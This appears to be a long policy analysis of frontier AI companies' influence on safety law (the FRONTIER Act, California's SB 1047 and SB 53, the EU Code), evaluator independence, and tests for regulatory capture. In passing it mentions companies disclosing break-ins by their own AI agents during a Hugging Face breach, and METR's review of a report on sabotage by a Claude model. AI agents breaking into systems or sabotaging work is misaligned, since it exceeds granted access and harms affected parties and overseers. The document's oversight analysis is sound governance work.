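OpenAI admitted that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, said that making such safeguards compulsory would hurt smaller developers and give OpenAI a "moat" against competition. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction in holding both views. Kimura's company specialises in AI control systems, so it might win customers if the safeguards became compulsory.

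OpenAI had made the same point about small companies in its 2025 letter to Newsom, when it wanted fewer state rules. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern. A developer just above the threshold for the large tier spends about $330 million a year on AI, so a $5 million audit, as assumed in the earlier example, would add about 1.5% to that spending. Monitoring costs also grow with the amount of training, so they favor the biggest companies less than a fixed fee would.

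An emergency order, like the licences proposed in 2023, could not recall weights that developers had already published. A verifier might also judge an open-weight model more harshly because users can remove its safeguards. Only open-weight developers rich enough for the very large tier would need a verifier. Meta would almost certainly qualify, but most start-ups would not. Lehane argued that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier, and said OpenAI did not want safety rules to become "open-weights policy by another name". However, the threshold of 10^26 operations is fixed, so many developers of open models will pass it if their models stay four months behind the frontier.

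The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them could spare developers behind the frontier from the rules as computing becomes cheaper. Anthropic asked for the same one-way rule in SB 1047 but did not get it. The rule creates a safety risk, because better algorithms may let developers build dangerous models with less computing power than the law anticipates.

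### Share offerings and public fear

Anthropic and OpenAI issued their warnings while preparing to sell shares to the public and shortly before the midterm elections. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought they were using safety to present themselves as the best choice for investors and to raise barriers to entering the industry. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) also quotes Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team. She argued that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI.

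Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, feared that the resulting rules would not restrain anybody, whereas Rolfes feared that they would keep competitors out. Kokotajlo thinks the danger of extinction is real and that the companies' proposals weaken the public pressure that might have led to stronger measures.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, which is true, and those calls began before its share offering. OpenAI's spokesperson cited the company's training pause, which is the better answer because it delayed products that investors were waiting for. Even so, the timing is a reason to judge both companies by the text of the rules they support rather than by how alarming their essays are.

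### Embedded evaluators and METR's independence

Amodei suggested METR as one of the outside organisations that could examine Anthropic from within. Sacks replied that METR was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. This policy rules out the simplest conflict of interest, in which an auditor softens its findings to keep a paying client. It does not address Sacks's objection, which was about personal and financial ties. AI safety is a small field, and people in it know one another and change employers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Such ties are a reason to examine METR's work closely, and some of it is public.

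METR has criticised Anthropic when it had reason to, which is the clearest test of its independence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had been more favourable about a separate report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, whose evidence it considered generally clear. METR also calculated the 1.97-fold acceleration from Anthropic's unredacted August report, where the company had said only that the figure was below two. An evaluator trying to protect Anthropic would have had little reason to publish either the adverse review or that number.

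METR's dependence on companies for access is a bigger problem than its friendships. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies let it test their best internal models, see the models' unedited reasoning, and review confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. In return, each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. A company could therefore block an embarrassing detail without readers knowing it was missing. Companies that refuse to take part escape scrutiny altogether.

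Embedding has been tried on a small scale. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses. A person inside a company can see things that no questionnaire would reveal, such as whether engineers ignore alerts from their monitoring software. But an embedded tester works among the people under examination and has to leave if the company withdraws the invitation.

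Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI who now works at the evaluation company Transluce, was interested in embedding but found it "a little ambiguous" what the companies meant. He noticed that they were not asking for more oversight by CAISI and preferred to choose their own evaluators. This criticism is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which had promised staff and computing power to CAISI after the Fable suspension, but it does apply to the September promises, which let the companies decide who came in and what those people could see.

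The FRONTIER Act would improve on those promises by guaranteeing access, sending findings straight to the government and requiring every verifier to disclose its funding. METR might not qualify for a licence if the Under Secretary decided that free computing credits or former colleagues compromised its independence. A very strict independence rule could exclude most people who know how to do the work.

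### The White House accord and the FTC inquiry

President Trump dismissed talk of AI endangering humanity as a "HOAX" that helped China. But on 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

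For the companies, the accord resembled the promises several of them had made to Biden in 2023. The outside auditor was an improvement, but each company would again police itself, and the accord included none of the mandatory rules OpenAI had requested.

A day later, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC enforces laws against misleading the public and restricting competition, so it could punish a company for a false safety claim or challenge an agreement between companies to slow AI development.

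### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

The most disputed part of the FRONTIER Act was its effect on the states. As introduced, it would stop them from adopting or enforcing new requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the targeted laws as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315. States could still pass general consumer laws and protect children from chatbots.

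The July bill set a federal ceiling that was in one respect stricter than the June draft's. The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill's ceiling covered fewer subjects but had no end date, so if the federal rules became outdated, no state could add to them until Congress acted again.

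*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the earlier draft, while the union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen were among those who scrutinised its treatment of state laws. The draft also protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill dropped this protection, though a separate bill by Obernolte would protect them. Because whistleblowing is not one of the three areas, California's protections would probably have survived.

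*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. The election then changed the balance of power, with Democrats winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat. He wants federal safety standards, independent verification and fines, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

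On 19 November Trahan published a plan to make federal law a floor for state rules instead of a ceiling. It would displace weaker state rules and leave stronger ones in place (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her new version would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lieu, newly elected to the Democratic leadership, also rejected a ceiling and was drafting his own bill.

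A federal floor would deny developers the main thing they stood to gain from a federal law, a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association claims that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure is a poor guide to what a floor would cost. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws, and a developer that met strong federal requirements would already comply with most of them. A floor would matter more in future, because a state could again try to ban unreasonably dangerous models, as New York initially did.

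OpenAI's position on a federal floor is hard to predict. In June it supported displacing state laws once a comprehensive federal framework existed. In September Lehane wrote that agreement among the states did not mean "freezing requirements in place". That is consistent with a floor, but he was describing what states should do until Congress acts.

| Subject | What developers gained | What they lost or did not get |
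|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Written reasons, time limits and a hearing | The government could stop a model before it harmed anyone |
| Outside checks | Freedom to choose among licensed verifiers | Verifiers could criticise the framework itself and report directly to officials |
| Penalties | A good-faith defence against charges of misleading model reports | Fines that grow every day |
| Coverage | Thresholds that officials could only raise | Duties for companies with much lower revenue than under state laws |
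| State laws | A ceiling with no end date, in the July text | Only a floor, in Trahan's November plan |
| Slowing down together | Nothing | No antitrust exemption and no agreed conditions for a pause |

None of this was law by the beginning of December. Trahan had not released the full text of her new version, and the old one had not reached the House floor. In the new Congress, Democrats will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override.

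## What the cases show about developers' influence on law

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School set a demanding test for capture, which requires that regulation consistently or repeatedly move away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes this definition and explains that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to show what caused it.

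Applying the test takes three steps:

1. State what the public interest required.
2. Show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry acted to bring this about.

The first step causes the most disagreement. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for the public interest in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well when an agency applies an existing law, but less well when companies influence the law itself, as they did in most of the cases here.

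Experts disagree about what AI regulation should achieve. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy specialists for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and the specialists named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* argues that scholars have never found an objective way to identify regulatory capture because its usual definition depends on a value judgement.

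Companies can exploit this vagueness. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, who both had an interest in keeping open-weight models unregulated.

### Why a match between a request and a law is not enough

A company may ask for something that legislators would have done anyway, so the passage of a provision it supported can be weak evidence of its influence. Suppose a legislature would adopt a popular provision 80% of the time without a company's help and 90% of the time with it. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the company had influence should raise that estimate only to 53% when the provision becomes law (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)).

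Now suppose the provision is unusual and had a 10% chance of adoption without the company and a 60% chance with it. The same observer should raise the estimate to 86% (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1)).

Incident reporting rules are weak evidence of developers' influence, because academics and advocacy groups wanted them too. The EU drafters' decision to make discrimination an optional risk is somewhat stronger evidence, since Google and Microsoft had asked for it in identical words. An official's statement, such as Senator Wiener's remark that his amendments to SB 1047 addressed Anthropic's concerns, can be better evidence than either.

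Officials can also acknowledge a company's arguments without following them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. The study found that agencies made no related change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they cited a public comment.

A mismatch does not rule out influence. A company may persuade officials so early that nobody drafts the option it dislikes.

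*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few companies. Frontier AI meets all three, which is a good reason to look for capture but does not show that it happened. As Wei and colleagues point out, industry influence that benefits the public is not capture, and neither is a bad policy that industry had no part in.

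### The eight cases compared

| Case | Evidence developers supplied | Independent check | What developers asked for | Outcome in law by early December 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate warnings, 2023 | Biological tests and forecasts | A hired contractor described the tests, but nobody repeated them | Licences or compulsory tests, and audits | An order requiring reports, revoked in 2025 | Nobody now |
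| Company frameworks, from 2023 | Their own policies and risk reports | Outside researchers scored the policies, and METR read some unredacted reports | That their policies inform legislation | Several laws and the EU Code require frameworks | Companies those laws cover, and signatories of the Code |
| EU AI Act and Code, from 2022 | Descriptions and demonstrations of safeguards | None at first, but the AI Office can now test models | Lighter duties, then a weaker Code | Binding duties, with details in a voluntary Code | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations |
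| SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic's experience with its own framework, and a forecast of misuse | None published | Anthropic wanted less enforcement before harm, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill | Vetoed | Nobody |
| SB 53 and similar state laws, 2025–26 | Warnings in system cards | Little, apart from an outside test of virology knowledge | Anthropic wanted a legal minimum, and OpenAI wanted other regimes to count as compliance | Duties to publish and follow a framework, with audits only in Illinois | Mainly large developers |
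| Reports on China, 2025–26 | Accounts of espionage and copying | No published check of the companies' records | Chip controls and action against copying | Bills awaiting final votes | Mainly chip sellers and foreign laboratories, if the bills pass |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Results on finding and exploiting software flaws | UK AISI tested the model | Time for defenders to prepare, and later a legal process for blocking unsafe models | An order setting up voluntary testing | Federal agencies, while developers can choose |
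| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Disclosures of their own agents' break-ins | Hugging Face had its own records | Compulsory federal testing, assessment and reporting | A bill that had not reached the House floor | Nobody yet |

Better evidence did not lead to stricter law. A government body tested Mythos Preview, yet the order that followed let developers choose whether to take part. The state laws are binding, although they relied largely on company documents that outsiders could not check. This is probably because the states required little beyond what leading developers were already doing. Legislators therefore needed less evidence to justify the requirements, and companies had less reason to fight them.

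Developers were also more successful at removing duties than at adding them. Congress enacted none of the licensing, testing or audit rules that Altman and Amodei requested in 2023. But California dropped its audit requirement, New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and the White House cut the government's early access period from 90 days to 30.

One explanation is that companies request strict rules in public and resist them in private. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that publicly support regulation are often much less supportive in private. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* similarly argues that the US government had accepted an approach led by industry expertise, and that much of the industry then fought even the narrow SB 1047.

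The same pattern could appear even if every company were sincere. An American bill normally needs approval from two chambers and a president or governor. A company that wants a new duty has to persuade all three, but persuading one may be enough to block it.

None of the laws in force puts its main burden on small developers, which counts against the charge that large companies used safety rules to keep newcomers out. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were not very worried about this. Most feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run could cost billions of dollars.

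The reports on China deserve more suspicion because they combine poorly checked evidence with requests that would mainly restrict other companies. But companies disagreed there too, so anyone who alleges capture has to say which ones they think captured the law. Nvidia opposed the chip controls that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted, just as OpenAI opposed the version of SB 1047 that Anthropic cautiously favoured.

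The EU Code's treatment of discrimination comes closest to passing Carpenter and Moss's test. The AI Act provides a standard for the public interest because it mentions fundamental rights. The Code's third draft moved away from that standard after two companies asked for the change. However, nobody has shown that their request caused the change, and the drafters partly reversed it in the final Code.

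The removal of SB 53's audit requirement is the next strongest example of developers' influence. The requirement followed expert advice, and lawmakers dropped it after industry objections, but the public record does not connect any particular company to that decision.

It is easier to show that Anthropic influenced SB 1047 than to judge whether the changes were good. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, named Anthropic as an influence, but people who want safe AI still disagree about whether the amendments made the bill worse.

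Carpenter describes capture as a spectrum from weak to strong. SB 53 would be near the weak end at most, because even without audits it gave developers new duties.

### How two provisions spread

The threshold of 10^26 operations determines which developers a law covers, and much of what they must do comes from the duty to follow a framework. Companies had far more visible influence on that duty than on the threshold.

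| Text | Compute threshold | Developer's own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | 10^26 operations | Not required |
| SB 1047, final text, 2024 | 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training costs | Publish and follow one, and take reasonable care |
| EU AI Act, 2024, and Code, 2025 | 10^25 operations | Signatories write one that meets set criteria |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Large developers publish and follow one, with no required standard of safety |
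| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 operations, with revenue and spending tests for heavier duties | Large developers publish and follow one that meets federal minimum requirements |

Among these laws and bills, the 10^26 figure first appears in Biden's order, which gives no reason for choosing it. Five months earlier, Altman had accepted a compute threshold as the easiest option, but his testimony does not explain how officials settled on the number.

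California used the same figure in SB 1047 and SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors kept it. Legislators may simply have found it convenient to copy a number that companies and officials already knew. The EU's choice of 10^25 shows that legislators had alternatives.

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of danger over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, far below the threshold. Officials could correct for this only by lowering the threshold.

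That makes the power to change the threshold important, and a company's wishes are easier to trace here. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic had asked California for the same rule two years earlier, and California refused. The sponsors may have taken the idea from Anthropic, or they may have wanted to spare companies that had fallen behind the frontier. Trump's June 2026 order avoided the problem by using a secret measure of cyber capability instead of computing power.

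The duty to follow a framework more clearly originated in industry. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In January and February 2024, some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were already worried that such policies, along with the companies' promises to the White House, "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". Wei and colleagues added that this is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

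Legislators also shaped the idea of requiring safety protocols. Wiener's first draft of SB 1047, which came five months before Anthropic's letter, already required a written protocol. Anthropic then asked for more freedom over the contents, in exchange for liability if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

SB 53 gave developers the freedom but not the liability, which made it milder in this respect than Anthropic's own proposal of the previous year. It is therefore hard to describe the law as Anthropic's plan enacted. It fits better with the view of a former congressional staffer, who told Wei and colleagues in 2024 that large companies might want to make their existing practices compulsory, because this would save them from spending more on compliance while forcing competitors to reach the same level.

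The FRONTIER Act would limit some of that freedom by setting minimum requirements. Legislators can therefore make a company's idea stricter when they borrow it, though Congress has not yet passed the bill.

### What researchers have measured

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 40- to 60-minute interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

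| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about a model | 9 |
| Status, or deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
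| Influence through the media | 7 |

Senator Kennedy asked whether Altman was qualified to administer AI rules, which illustrates the status developers can have with lawmakers. Developers can also set the agenda more subtly by keeping a debate on technical details. The former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics, an argument an outsider can hardly win.

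The interview sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. The figure of 15 out of 17 counts the interviews in which experts treated agenda-setting as important, not the policies it changed. The interviews took place before California passed either of its bills. Most experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured, although many were concerned about the amount of industry influence.

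In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, including lobbying, officials moving to jobs in industry, and exaggerated claims about technology. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Their definition of "Big AI" includes Apple, Amazon and Nvidia as well as the frontier developers.

Researchers had collected 25 of the articles while discussing regulation and regulatory capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories, so the choice of articles greatly affected how often it was found.

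Identifying the mechanisms also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, had at least one mechanism in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and settled on a final list.

Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the most common category was evading the law, for example by ignoring or stretching rules on privacy and copyright. If true, this is serious misconduct, but a company can break a rule without having captured the people who wrote it. Birhane and colleagues argue, however, that repeated violations can become normal and so weaken the law in practice. They call the situation an emergency but acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

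Tran and colleagues tested a more specific idea, Wendy Wagner's theory that companies gain control by supplying most of the technical information. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They excluded comments shorter than two pages and near-identical campaign letters, and used language models to find the sources each comment cited.

Businesses supplied less evidence than other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

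This is useful evidence against a simple version of Wagner's theory, but it does not settle whether the theory holds for frontier AI. The "business" category includes companies of every kind, so the few frontier developers could behave differently from the average. Comparing comments of equal length also does not address Wagner's concern about the volume of submissions.

A citation count also gives a link to a news article the same weight as a link to a system card with test results that only the developer could have produced. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether any of those sources influenced a regulator.

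The study did find that a few organisations cited their own work heavily. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses, 13 were civil society groups and nine were universities, so the habit is not limited to industry.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, offer a theory of how safety research can influence law. They build on Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law's burdens and changing the law, and argue that dangerous-capability evaluations can help companies change it. In their account, companies describe the science of testing as immature, which gives legislators a reason to wait, and promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has become dangerous. Officials come to see the companies as the technical authorities and their voluntary promises as a reasonable alternative to law.

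Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, which Yew and Judge cite, fits part of this account. In it, Amodei wrote that the immature science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", but he could have been right about the science. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail to protect people, nor do they show how often officials accept voluntary promises instead of law. The EU Code and the FRONTIER Act show that lawmakers can base stricter rules on the same kinds of tests.

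Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers the Senate hearings at which Altman and Amodei testified. Leach examined six hearings, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, for shared assumptions about AI that reflected the industry's view of the public interest. This method can reveal influence that never appears as a request for a particular clause, but it covers only what people said in public.

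These studies can reach different conclusions without contradicting one another. Interviews show what informed people believe, news counts show what journalists found out and chose to report, and citation counts show what organisations wrote for the public record. A company could submit a comment that cites few sources, attract little press coverage and still be very persuasive in a private meeting.

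None of the methods can measure how much a closed briefing influences policy. When Anthropic described Mythos to officials in April 2026, it filed no public comment that Tran and colleagues could have counted. Birhane and colleagues would have counted a news story about the briefing as one instance of a private meeting, however much or little it changed policy. An expert might have heard about the briefing, but would probably not have known which arguments persuaded the officials.

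Internal documents can fill some of this gap. OpenAI's 2022 White Paper let readers compare the company's private requests with the eventual law, but not judge how much the document had influenced it.

### Lobbying records

Lobbying records give a rough picture of some private contact. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023. Industry had hired 85% of them. In Europe, 77% of the AI meetings that senior members of the Commission registered that year were with industry.

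These figures show that companies had more opportunities than other groups to persuade officials, but they do not record what anyone said. They are also too old to cover the campaigns of 2025 and 2026.

American companies report their federal lobbying spending every quarter, but the reports do not break it down by subject. Meta and Google lobby on privacy, competition and advertising as well as AI, so their totals are not directly comparable with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Federal totals are also a poor guide to lobbying in California or New York, where state legislators wrote the first binding American laws on frontier AI.

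### Proposed remedies

Wei and colleagues consider it urgent to build expertise in government and civil society, and suggest fully funding NIST, the federal measurement agency. The cases support government testing more strongly than the other remedies considered here. UK AISI's results on Mythos Preview let people judge Anthropic's warning without having to trust Anthropic.

Besides money, evaluators need a legal right to test the current version of a model. UK AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview used an outdated one. Evaluators should also publish their own findings, which CAISI left to the developer in the case of Fable 5.

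Companies could also influence the testers. Anthropic offered staff and computing power to government evaluators, and Wei and colleagues describe government roles that depend on outside funding, which companies can supply. The former congressional staffer thought that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. This might mean the experts had absorbed the industry's views or had spotted rules that would not work. Public funding would at least remove one reason to suspect industry influence.

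Independent funding would help private evaluators for the same reason. METR already refuses payment for evaluations, but under the FRONTIER Act developers would still choose their own licensed verifiers.

A levy would separate developers from evaluators more completely. Developers would pay a public body, which would choose and pay the evaluator. If the five companies subject to SB 53's heaviest duties in autumn 2025 each paid the $5 million assumed in the earlier example, the levy would raise $25 million a year. It would not remove personal ties between evaluators and developers. One expert told Wei and colleagues that AI auditors attend many of the same events as the companies they may have to assess, and probably absorb some of their views.

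Disclosing lobbyists' meetings with policymakers is the easiest remedy, but the experts expected less of it. Most doubted that transparency would be enough to restrain industry influence, and one thought that publishing the meetings would help slightly. Another was more hopeful and cited the American laws on registering lobbyists and foreign agents as examples of strictly enforced disclosure.

The European Commission's register shows how many meetings companies had, but not what changed in the drafts as a result. For the Code of Practice, minutes of the developers' workshops would have been much more informative. In California, a public log of who proposed each amendment to SB 53 could have shown who wanted to remove the audits, since Wiener's office would not say.

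Governments could also restrict officials' contact with companies. Birhane and colleagues point to proposals from tobacco control for binding rules on how officials and industry interact. Such rules could limit private lobbying over a bill's text, but they would have to allow contact for testing, because evaluators need developers' help to examine an unreleased model.

Some briefings will have to stay confidential, since details of a biological test or a software flaw could help an attacker. Officials could still publish the date and subject of each briefing, the company's name, and any change in law the company requested.
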